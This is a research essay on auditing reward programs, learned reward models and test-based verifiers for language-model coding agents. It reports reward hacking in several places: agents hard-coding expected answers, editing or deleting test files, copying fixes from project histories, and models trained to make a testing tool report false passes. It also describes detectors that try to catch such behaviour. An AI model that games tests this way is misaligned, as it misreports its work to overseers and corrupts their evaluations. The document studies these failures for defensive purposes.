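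A research group could collect better evidence by recording every objection that reviewers raise before training and keeping the original reward. It could then train agents on both the original and the corrected reward, using agents as capable as the ones it plans to deploy. This would let the group count the objections that prevented an exploit, the false alarms and the exploits that reviewers missed.

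## Tasks without known state variables, and learned reward models

The agent that flipped the brick exploited a reward program that measured height from the wrong point, but an auditor could have looked up which point it used. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a reward program can read a block's height directly. A robot in a kitchen has a camera image instead, and an agent that operates a phone has the contents of the screen.

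*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards that track a robot's progress on its task. It finds that rewards built on stored state variables can be highly effective in simulators and in places fitted with suitable sensors. Elsewhere the variables are often noisy, incomplete or missing. Almost all the reward programs discussed so far ran in simulators, which makes reward code look easier to audit than it would be for most real tasks.

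### The block program with a camera

If the block-lifting robot has only a camera, the line that calculated the block's height has to call an image classifier instead. The classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and a description and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well they match.

```python
def reward(state, action, after):
    lifted = classifier(after.image, "the cube is 20 cm above the table")
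    if lifted >= 0.9 and after.joint_speed <= 0.2:
        return 2.25
    # the distance and grasp terms would need detectors too
```

This code is as easy to read as the original. An auditor can see that success requires a nearly still arm and earns 2.25. But `lifted >= 0.9` lacks the definite meaning that `height >= 0.20` had. A score of 0.9 might correspond to 20 cm, to 12 cm, or to a block in the upper half of the picture, depending on the network's weights and the pictures it trained on. The success test was the only part of the program that expressed the task, and most of that test is now inside the network.

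Small error rates matter more here than in a photo search. Suppose the classifier passes 1% of the pictures in which the block is still on the table. If these errors were independent, an arm that did nothing for 100 steps would collect the success bonus in 63% of episodes. Real errors are seldom independent. A classifier usually makes the same mistake whenever the scene looks the same, so the agent can learn to reproduce scenes that are wrongly passed.

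For example, if the camera is 40 cm above the table and points straight ahead, a block that the arm holds 20 cm up, half a metre from the camera, appears at the same height in the picture as a block lying on the table a metre away. The block on the table looks half as large. If the classifier relies on the block's position in the picture and ignores its size, the arm can earn the bonus by pushing the block to the far side of the table. No one could predict this from the code, and someone who suspected it would have to test the network with pictures.

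### Code that GPT-4 wrote from two pictures

Eureka and Text2Reward avoid this problem because their programs read the simulator's variables. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Code as Reward*, had GPT-4 write programs that take pictures as input. GPT-4 saw the first frame of a task and a frame in which the agent had reached the goal. It then answered a fixed series of requests:

1. Find the agent in the first picture and write a script that returns its location.
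2. Work out the task from the second picture, and describe the relevant objects.
3. Divide the task into a chosen number of steps.
4. For each step, write one program that finds the objects involved and another that checks whether the step is complete.

With n steps, the agent earns 1/n for completing each one in order, on top of any reward from the environment.

Venuto and colleagues say they use code partly because rewards taken directly from a vision model are generally neither interpretable nor verifiable. They add that code can be inspected before deployment. But they decided against having people check the programs, because the scripts are complex and human review would be hard to scale. A person handled the code only to assemble the separate scripts into one reward function.

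They instead used an automatic check that ran each program on two expert trajectories and 100 random ones. Every step had to be complete in both expert trajectories and in fewer than a set percentage of the random ones. If a program failed, GPT-4 tried again. The check caught a number of wrong programs, and it is a good way to find ones that always or never fire.

Testing a program on expert and random trajectories is much weaker against exploits. Even if the program never fires on 100 random trajectories, it could still fire on up to about 3% of them in the long run. More importantly, a trained agent behaves neither like an expert nor at random. An expert would lift the block, and an arm moving at random would rarely push it to the far side of the table, so a program that mistook this push for a lift would probably pass the test.

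### What the code needs besides a good model

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) measured how much reward code depends on extra information in three simulated robot tasks: opening a drawer, moving a ball into a goal and sweeping an object into a hole. The paper followed the method of Venuto and colleagues for code that reads pictures, and Language to Rewards for code that reads numerical data about the robot. The success rates below are for agents trained on the resulting rewards.

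| Input to the reward | Model | Extra information | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| Pictures | GPT-4o | An expert demonstration | 79% |
| Numerical data | Llama 3 70B | None | 0% |
| Numerical data | Llama 3 70B | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% |
| Numerical data | GPT-4o | None | 5% |
| Numerical data | GPT-4o | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% |
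| Pictures | PaliGemma, writing no code | None | 72% |

The last row describes a learned reward model. PaliGemma, a small open vision model, judged which pictures better satisfied the task, and the researchers trained a neural network to give higher rewards to the pictures PaliGemma chose. This did as well as the best reward code, within the margins of error. It needed no demonstration, state variables or leading commercial model, but it produced a reward that nobody can read. In a wider comparison that included a web-browsing test, a word game and the dungeon game NetHack, learning a reward model was the only approach that worked everywhere. Reward code did well mainly where the environment supplied named features.

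These models are two years old, and a leading commercial model now seems less necessary. Information about the environment is harder to do without, because a model that writes better code still has to determine what the inputs mean.

### Recovering a reward from demonstrations

GRACE, the method by Sapora and colleagues, gets that information from recordings of an expert. It requires no description of the task beyond what the recordings contain, and it works as follows:

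1. A language model reads some expert trajectories and writes a set of reward programs.
2. The system scores each program by how well it separates expert states from the states in random trajectories.
3. The model sees states that a program scored badly and rewrites the program. The system keeps the best versions and repeats this for up to 100 generations.
4. For some tasks, an agent trains on the best program, and the states it visits become new negative examples.

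The score in the second step, which the paper calls fitness, is

f(r) = E[log D(s)] over expert states + E[log(1 − D(s))] over negative states

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), r(s) is the program's reward for state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a there. D is close to 1 when the reward is high and close to 0 when it is very low, so a good program gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the rest.

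The programs reached an accuracy of 1.0 on held-out recordings from 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". An accuracy of 1.0 means that every expert state scored higher than every negative one. Eight expert and eight negative trajectories per task were enough to reach it, while one of each gave an accuracy of 0.61. The programs also reached 1.0 on recordings of people using a phone's clock app.

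Agents trained on these rewards often did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The table gives returns for four simulated walking robots, with reward code written by GPT-4o. GAIL learns a neural network reward from demonstrations, and Sapora and colleagues tested it with 10 and with 200.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
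| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 1,902 | 2,056 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 790 | 1,982 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 3,871 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 4,772 | 6,521 |

Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, produced similar returns, so the need for a commercial model looks weaker than it did in 2024. The neural network did better only on the humanoid, and only with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state.

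None of these programs had to interpret a picture, although the language model saw pictures while writing them. The BabyAI programs receive a grid of codes for each square's object and colour, and the phone programs receive the system's own text description of the screen's buttons and labels. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that code is poorly suited to raw images, and give "navigate to the cat" as a task for which a program would be hard to write. GRACE therefore shows that reward code can work outside robot simulators, provided other software has already turned the scene into symbols.

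### What a reader finds in GRACE's programs

Sapora and colleagues report no test with human readers, although they present readability as a main advantage of the method. They describe some wrong programs. One, for opening two doors, did not check that the agent opened them in the right order. Another, for putting two balls in opposite rooms, rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. A reader comparing either program with the instruction should notice the omission. To fix such errors, they suggest adding more negative trajectories.

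Their appendix prints several programs in full, so other people can audit them. The reward for setting a phone timer has 220 lines. It converts the request into hours, minutes and seconds, looks for a matching time on the screen, and gives 100 points if it finds one. Otherwise it gives less than 1 point, mostly for digits entered correctly so far. Since an episode lasts 20 steps, the agent can't earn more by delaying the finish than by finishing. The BabyAI program passes the same check, because hovering beside the target earns 0.5 points per step, or at most 50 over 100 steps, and reaching it earns 100.

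A slower reading of the timer program turns up several problems:

- If the request is "five minutes", in words, the program finds no digits and sets the goal to one minute. If it is "1.5 hours", the goal becomes five hours.
- The program contains a function called `_is_timer_running` but never calls it. A comment near the end confirms that a timer counts as set even if nobody has started it.
- The program accepts the text "5 minutes 0 seconds" anywhere on the screen, without checking that the timer is open. An agent could type those words into a search box and collect 100 points.
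- On a phone with a 24-hour clock, the program could read 10:00 in the morning as a ten-minute timer if the word "timer" follows closely enough in the screen's description.

A reader can find all of these in the program's text, without a training run. The second may be harmless, since the matching benchmark task is called ClockTimerEntry and may only require the digits. Any agent that can type in other apps could exploit the third.

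The accuracy of 1.0 did not reveal these problems. The test set included only a fifth of the 28 expert recordings for the three clock tasks. The negative recordings came from other apps, such as Calculator and Settings, and are unlikely to include someone typing a fake timer into a search box. Training the agent was not a demanding test either, because its average success rate on the clock tasks stayed between about 0.68 and 0.72.

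The Hopper program is only 37 lines long, but it is harder to audit. It refers to the robot's state by number, as in `state[0]` and `state[5]`, and its comments describe these entries as "features" that tend to be negative or positive for experts. A reader would have to look up what each entry measures in the simulator's documentation. The program describes how the expert's data differed from the agent's, and nothing in it states that the goal is to hop forward.

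It also contains a sign error. Two lines supposedly give a "strong bonus" for negative values of the first two entries:

```python
reward += jnp.minimum(0.0, state[0]) * 2.0
reward += jnp.minimum(0.0, state[1]) * 2.0
```

If `state[0]` is −1, the first line adds −2 to the reward and a later line subtracts another 0.5. A value of −1 therefore lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the program slightly favours positive values, contrary to its comments. As with the faulty penalties in Eureka's and REvolve's programs, a reader can find this error by trying two numbers. The error again did little visible harm, since the trained robot scored almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

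Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward program can follow its definition exactly and still reward the wrong behaviour when its available variables miss something important about the task. The timer program is a good example, because it specifies exactly which strings count as a timer, but some of those strings are not timers.

### The same mistake inside a neural network

One version in the history of a BabyAI program has a rule that gives the full success reward when the target is no longer visible. The assumption is written in the comment above the rule: `# object gone -> picked up / carried`. A reader can see at once that the rule would wrongly reward the agent if the target disappeared for some other reason. Another version instead requires the target to be directly in front of the agent.

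Michaud and colleagues found almost the same rule in a neural network, but finding it took much more work. They trained the network to predict the reward in a grid world where the agent had to reach a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. To compute it correctly, the network needed the goal's position before the move and the agent's position after it.

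The researchers made a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. The network responded mainly to the picture after the move. They guessed that the reward depended only on whether a goal block was still visible, since the agent covers the block when it reaches it. They then tested this with handmade pictures. The network gave a reward of nearly 1 when there was no goal block, about 0 when there were two goal blocks and the agent was on one of them, and a negative reward when there were many goal blocks.

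This audit of a learned reward model succeeded, but the grid was only 11 by 11 and the correct rule was one sentence long. The researchers also had to know that rule to find the network's behaviour suspicious. Anyone who could read the comment in the code version would have had the same information in seconds.

Michaud and colleagues found the rule but still couldn't tell whether it mattered. When they put goal blocks in both corners, the network's outputs changed a lot, but agents trained on those outputs did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network penalised every step on which both goals were visible, so reaching one was still best. The rule would fail badly in an environment with an object that removed the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object.

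Their experiment with the submarine game Seaquest gave a similar result. The network had learned to predict points from the score display, and its predictions became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. But an agent trained on the noisier reward scored 58% as much as one trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was present. The saliency map had correctly identified what the network used, but it was little help in predicting how the agent would do without the display.

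The difficulty is partly mathematical, because a saliency map treats every change in the output as important, even one that comes only from shaping. Swapping the rewards of the two best states may barely change the output but completely alter the policy. Michaud and colleagues suggest that better inspection tools could start from a measure such as EPIC. They also warn that their own methods, which can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to, could give "a false sense of security".

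They still think it better to inspect the reward than the policy. A passenger in an unfamiliar city can predict that the car will reach the airport without being able to predict each turn. Similarly, an agent's goal may stay simple while its methods become too complicated to follow. This argument also applies to reward programs and is a good reason to keep looking for rewards that people can read.

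### Learned rewards in the shape of a tree

A designer who has to learn the reward from data can choose a more readable model than an ordinary neural network. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained small decision trees as reward models. Each branch uses the state variables to calculate the probability of going left or right, and each path ends in a leaf that holds a reward.

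They tested this on CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole. A state counted as good if the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre. A program ranked pairs of random trajectories by this rule, and the tree learned from the rankings. The resulting tree had three branches and four leaves.

Heatmaps of the branches showed that the tree had learned to reward small pole angles, but none showed a clear boundary for the cart's position. This was because of the training data, in which a randomly moving cart usually drops the pole long before it reaches the edge of the track. The learned reward therefore omitted half of the task, which was keeping the cart on the track.

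An ordinary test would have missed this, because agents that started near the centre performed about as well with the tree as with a neural network reward, and both did well on the true task. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, meaning that the reward is wrong but the agent's behaviour looks right. They had to start the cart at the edge of the allowed range to expose the problem through behaviour. Someone reading the tree only had to know that position mattered and notice that it was missing, much as Knox and colleagues compared driving rewards with a list of outcomes. This is the clearest case so far in which reading a learned reward revealed a flaw that the agent's performance had hidden.

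The tree can produce two kinds of reward, and the one that is easier to read is harder for the agent to learn from. A "soft" reward averages the values of all the leaves, weighted by their probabilities, while a "hard" reward uses only the most probable leaf. If a state has a 60% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 40% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, the soft reward is 0.6 and the hard reward is 1. The soft reward changes smoothly as the pole tilts, so the agent can learn from it more easily, but a reader can't trace its value to one path through the tree. If the agent trains on the soft reward, an auditor who reads the hard tree is checking a different reward from the one the agent uses.

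CartPole also has only a few state variables, all of them known. For pictures, Kalra and Brown replaced the simple calculation at each branch with a small neural network. People could then interpret a branch only by looking at pictures sorted by how likely the branch was to send each one left. The tree still shows the number of decisions and how they combine, but a person has to guess from examples what each decision is based on.

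### Testing learned rewards with examples

Examples can also explain a reward that has no readable structure. In the 2024 workshop paper *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert take part of an agent's trajectory and generate an alternative from the same starting state. The user sees both, with the average reward for each. If a car receives an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user can guess that the reward discourages swerving.

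The method chooses pairs that are short, similar and realistic but differ clearly in reward. Wehner and colleagues tested it on a grid world in which the agent rescues people from a burning building. In place of human users, they trained a second neural network on the explanations and measured how well it predicted the reward. Its predictions improved but remained imperfect. People may learn more than the network from the same examples, or less, so the test doesn't show how useful the explanations would be in an audit.

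More recent work on robots also relies on such tests. One test that Zhang and colleagues describe pairs a video with the wrong instruction. If the reward model's output still shows steady progress, the model is probably responding to movement or to the passage of time. Other tests use failed attempts, reversals and cases where the camera view doesn't show enough to judge. Their survey sorts all such tests by whether the reward is accurate, whether it still works in a new setting, and whether it helps a robot learn. All of them judge a reward model by its outputs, so examining the inside of the network has not become part of standard evaluation for this class of rewards.

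These tests are more systematic than the handmade pictures of the grid world but, like the checks in *Code as Reward*, they cover only situations that somebody thought to include.

### How much of a hybrid program an auditor can read

Sapora and colleagues propose combining the two approaches in future work. The language model would write the reward's logic as ordinary code and either call existing object detectors to interpret the picture or leave a gap for a small neural network trained on the demonstrations. They expect such a reward to be "largely interpretable", but they haven't tested either version.

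How much a reader can learn depends on how the program uses the network. In the camera version of the block program, the classifier decides almost everything, so reading the rest is of little use. But the robot has other sources of information. It can calculate the height of its gripper from its joint angles, and it can measure the gap between its fingers. For a 4 cm cube, a designer could write the success test like this:

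```python
def reward(state, action, after):
    high = after.gripper_z - HALF_SIDE >= 0.20
    holding = 0.035 <= after.finger_gap <= 0.045
    cube = classifier(after.hand_image, "a cube between the fingers") >= 0.9
    if high and holding and cube and after.joint_speed <= 0.2:
        return 2.25
    return 0.0
```

Pushing the block across the table now earns no reward, whatever the classifier outputs, because the gripper has to be 20 cm up with its fingers about 4 cm apart. An auditor can establish this from the code and the definitions of two sensor readings. The classifier can still mistake another object, or an empty gap between the fingers, for the cube, but these errors are narrower and easier to test with pictures. The new version also rejects a block resting on the forearm, which the original program would have accepted.

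When a program joins a sensor test and a classifier with `and`, both must pass, so the sensor test limits the effect of the classifier's mistakes. If the program instead added the classifier's score to the other terms, a high enough weight on that score would let the agent make up for failing every readable test.

An auditor of a hybrid program can therefore list each call to a network, assume the worst possible output, and work out how much reward the agent could get. Any call whose output could give the agent the full reward by itself needs as much testing as a complete learned reward model. The auditor should also record which version of the network the program calls, because retraining the network changes the reward without changing the code.

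This is easier with an existing detector than with a small network trained inside the reward. A cat detector is meant to detect cats, so anyone can check it against pictures of cats and other animals. A network trained only to make the whole reward fit the demonstrations may not compute anything that people can describe, and its variable name would be a guess about what it had learned.

Many useful tasks have no state variable comparable to the gripper's height. A robot that tidies a room, folds a shirt or looks for a cat has to judge the result largely from images. A reward program for such a task may be short and clear, but the networks it calls determine nearly all of what it rewards. Reading the program would tell an auditor which networks to test and how much the reward depends on each one.

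## Tests and verifiers used as rewards for language models

An ordinary program can often check a language model's output because it is already text, whereas a robot's reward program may need a neural network to find a block in a picture. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes code or answers a question, and a program called a verifier checks the result and returns the reward. The verifier might compare the final answer to a maths problem with a stored one, and for code it usually runs a set of tests. Public collections contain thousands of coding tasks with such tests, so this is probably the largest use of reward programs.

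*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of a task taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives a copy of a software project and an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature. It then submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The verifier runs tests that the agent doesn't see. Some of them fail on the original code and should pass once the patch has fixed the issue. Others already pass and should continue to pass. The reward is 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 otherwise.

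A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so training makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. If all eight pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

Rewards from tests and verifiers avoid several problems described in earlier sections. The agent receives the reward once, at the end, so it can't collect more by delaying the finish, and there are no shaping terms to separate from the task. An auditor rarely needs to know the discount factor. Any output that passes earns the maximum reward, so the auditor mainly needs to check whether wrong outputs can pass.

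### Three tests for a sorting function

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and this is the verifier:

```python
def reward(sort):
    passed = (
        sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
        and sort([5, 4]) == [4, 5]
        and sort([7]) == [7]
    )
    return 1.0 if passed else 0.0
```

Suppose a verifier rewards an agent for writing a sorting function that passes three tests. Anyone can confirm that the tests are correct. But if the agent can see them, it can earn the full reward without sorting anything, by submitting a lookup table that stores the three lists with their answers. A held-out test, which the agent hasn't seen, would catch this. For `[9, 8, 6]`, for example, the table has no entry. An auditor can't point to a wrong line in the verifier, because the problem is that tests are missing.

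Adding tests helps, but often less than people might expect. If a wrong program fails on a share f of possible inputs, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A program that fails on 5% of inputs therefore passes ten such tests about 60% of the time, and 59 tests are needed to bring that probability below 5%.

For sorting, the designer can check general properties of the output instead of examples. Checking only that the output is in order is not enough. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) recounts that GenProg, an early program-writing system, satisfied such a check by returning an empty list. The verifier also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. These two conditions together define sorting exactly. If the verifier applies them to new random lists each time, a lookup table is useless, and a reader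 can be confident in the verifier by reading its code. The remaining risk is that the submitted code interferes with the program that checks it.

Few programming tasks can be defined so briefly and completely. For a bug in a large project, the tests are usually examples the developers chose when they fixed it.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

The best-known audits of coding tests examine benchmarks, which are meant to measure finished models rather than train them. These audits are still relevant because benchmark tests have the same form as tests in training sets and come from the same kind of source.

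SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, after three software experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

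Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct work, which is the reverse of an exploit. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One set of tests, for instance, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The description never gives that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

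OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed, so the audit doesn't show that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed. This selection also made the audit unlikely to find tests that accept wrong work, since a model would tend to pass tasks with such tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five trained engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

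The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. A reviewer can find an unfair requirement by comparing the tests with the description, but has to think of a wrong solution to see that a test is missing.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers later repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan then had a language model try to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 100 tasks from the repaired version, once without seeing the tests and once with them. It appeared to succeed on 23 of the tasks. Other models, not people, judged these patches wrong, though each patch also failed a new test that the correct fix passed.

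### Audits of training sets

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a public set of 2,438 training tasks. They point out that such collections typically accept a task after checking only that the original code fails the tests and the developers' own fix passes. These checks show that the reward is attainable, but not that other correct fixes would earn it or that incorrect fixes would fail.

Two language models compared each requirement in the tests with the issue. If either model thought a requirement might reject correct work, the models wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. The researchers counted a task as flawed only if its tests rejected an alternative fix that at least one model considered reasonable. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had tests that rejected correct work.

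One of these issues asks for a warning message without giving its wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence the project's developers wrote. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed. Training on this task would teach the model to guess or remember a sentence. An auditor could find the flaw in a minute by comparing the test with the issue.

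The models' ratings from reading alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for one model and 95% for the other. This is encouraging for audits by reading, but the comparison favors the ratings because they partly determined the verdicts. If neither model objected to a requirement, the researchers accepted it without running anything.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the opposite error in a set of tasks that had already passed this check. Of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong. The researchers ran the code and confirmed that each of these broke something that had worked before. The model that wrote the patches could not see the tests, so it was not simply copying their answers.

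Rajan examined patches that had already been used for training. They came from recordings that other researchers had kept because the patches passed their tests. In the training data for the model SWE-agent-LM-32B, 19.4% of 873 patches gave a different result from the correct fix on a case described in the issue. A reviewing model classified most of these differences as harmless or unclear, but classified 6.9% of the patches as wrong. The share classified as wrong was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a sample from a third.

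These rates are much lower than the 26.1% in SWE-Gym, but they measure something different. Rajan counted patches that mishandled a case described in the issue, while Zhang and colleagues counted patches that damaged other parts of the software. The patches also came from different models.

The number of weak tests an audit finds also depends on the model that attacks them. Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two Claude models. On 22.4% of the tasks, the older model, Sonnet 4, wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. The newer one, Sonnet 5.5, did so on an average of 57.8% over three runs. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, but the newer model's rate was still higher, at 21.8% compared with 8.2%, when Rajan counted only differences on inputs stated in the issue. As in Pan and colleagues' experiments with larger networks,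 a stronger agent found more ways to exploit the same reward.

The effect on training is less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and again on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference. The benchmarks may also accept wrong patches, so they were poorly suited to measuring an improvement.

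*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on weak and strengthened tests for short Python problems, and Rajan reports a difference of 0.20 points. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites another study in which making half the verifiers too lenient reduced true ability by 7 points. Whether weak tests matter may depend on how often the model produces the wrong answers they accept.

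### Catching exploits in a model's output

If an auditor misses a gap in the tests, someone may still notice when a model exploits it. Gabor and colleagues compared several ways to detect such exploitation on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each coding agent worked in a folder containing the problem, most of its tests and the script that ran them, and could edit all of these files. The researchers withheld up to ten tests per problem.

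On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine submissions from three commercial agents passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Two were exploits, three were partial solutions that relied on patterns in the tests, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial solutions passed both the visible and held-out tests. A check for edited test files mostly flagged one agent for deleting the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

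The best method was to have a language model read the problem and the submitted program. On the sound problems, GPT-5 missed none of the known exploits and raised one false alarm. But the whole comparison contained only 12 positive cases. People mainly reviewed submissions that an automatic method had flagged, so the results probably exclude any exploit that every method missed.

The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers. OpenAI's agent, Codex, wrote the expected answers into its program on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference suggests that overly strict tests, the main flaw in the SWE-bench audits, can also encourage exploits. Copying the expected answer may be the only way to earn the reward when the tests reject valid answers.

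Language models did much worse on TRACE, the set of transcripts introduced by *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. About half of its 517 conversations between a user and a coding assistant contain planted exploits, which span 54 categories. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 combines missed exploits and false alarms, so these scores are not the share of exploits caught. If the paper averages the F1 scores for exploited and honest transcripts in the usual way, guessing by coin flip would score about 50%.

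The models were better at recognising changes to tests than at recognising exploits that required understanding the purpose of the work. They also accepted solutions too often when the user in the transcript had accepted them. TRACE is harder than EvilGenie because its conversations average 26 messages and another model wrote the exploits to be subtle. The tested models date from January 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

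*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines features of the finished files with simple classifiers trained on the model's internal calculations as it writes code. Given one cheating and one honest attempt at the same problem, the detector scored the cheating attempt higher 99.7% of the time. It caught 99% of cheating attempts while flagging 1% of honest ones. These results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which was told to pass the tests by any means necessary, so they may not carry over to models that cheat rarely or more subtly.

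Jiang and colleagues also used a version of the detector during training. The reward was

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's suspicion between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A reader can work out a minimum for λ before training. An honest attempt that fails earns about 0, while an exploit that passes and that the detector recognises with certainty earns 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the agent therefore does better by cheating and being caught than by failing honestly. The results of one set of training runs fit this calculation:

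| λ | Reward for a recognised exploit | Cheating share of passing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | −9 | 3% |

The formula doesn't show whether the detector will keep working once the agent trains against it. Jiang and colleagues tried a detector based on word patterns in the files, which initially ranked cheating attempts above honest ones 96% of the time but only 14% of the time by step 240. The agent still cheated in 46% of its passing solutions, but its code now contained few comments. Another detector, based on the code's structure and the test values it contained, kept working over the same period. The penalty based on internal calculations also kept working in their experiments, but it makes part of the reward unreadable, like the learned reward models in the previous section.

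### Who reads the verifiers

No laboratory appears to have published how many verifiers it trains on or how many of them a person has read. As a rough guide to the work involved, the SWE-bench Pro repair took 404 hours, or about 33 minutes for each of the 731 tasks. At that rate, SWE-Gym would take about 1,350 hours, and a set of 100,000 tasks would take one person about 30 years of full-time work. People could read every verifier in a small collection, but probably only a sample of a very large one.

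Language models are much cheaper. Rajan's tests on the 873 patches from SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data cost $45.88 in model fees, or about five cents per patch. But a model's judgment of a verifier isn't reliable enough by itself. When Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that could be checked rejected the correct fix. In one run, a model judged that seven of eight weak tasks had been repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

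It is better to have models propose flaws and repairs, then run code to check them. Rajan used this approach to obtain working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set. Zhang and colleagues applied the same principle by requiring the tests to reject an actual alternative fix. People can then focus on questions that running code can't settle, such as whether an alternative fix is a reasonable reading of the issue. In the SWE-Gym audit, two of the researchers independently examined 45 requirements that models had flagged as unfair, and both judged 33 of them unfair.

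Some verifier bugs are simple enough to find without a language model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests verifiers before training by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs. The bugs it considers include running only the visible tests and ignoring part of an answer. This is close to the audit that advocates of readable rewards have in mind, except that a program does most of the searching.

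*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checks before training will miss flaws that become apparent only as the agent improves. Its method repairs a verifier during training, after an agent has exploited it. The method leaves the reward for that attempt unchanged so that the agent has no incentive to hide the exploit. A repair takes effect only if it blocks the exploit and still accepts valid solutions. An auditor would need to review each new version of the verifier as well as the original.

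### When the agent can read the verifier too

A verifier that is clear to an auditor may also be clear to an agent that can read code. In the sorting example, the agent needed to see the three tests to build its lookup table. Rajan's attacks succeeded on only two of 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and the attacking model had read the verifier both times.

The obvious answer is to restrict the agent's access, because an auditor and an agent don't need to see the same files. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system that withholds the tests until grading and reverses any changes the agent makes to test files. Before these defences, agents edited test files at rates from 2.4% to 19.4%. The system also hides the project's history, which can contain the correct fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that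 the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from such histories.

Even when the tests are hidden, a model can know how the public software that runs them works. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on documents about how a common testing tool works, and then on coding tasks. The instructions for the coding tasks didn't mention exploits, but all four models learned to make the tool report success for wrong programs. The three methods the researchers studied failed against a stricter verifier, which ran the submitted function separately and compared the answers itself. An audit therefore has to cover how the verifier runs the submission as well as what the tests check.

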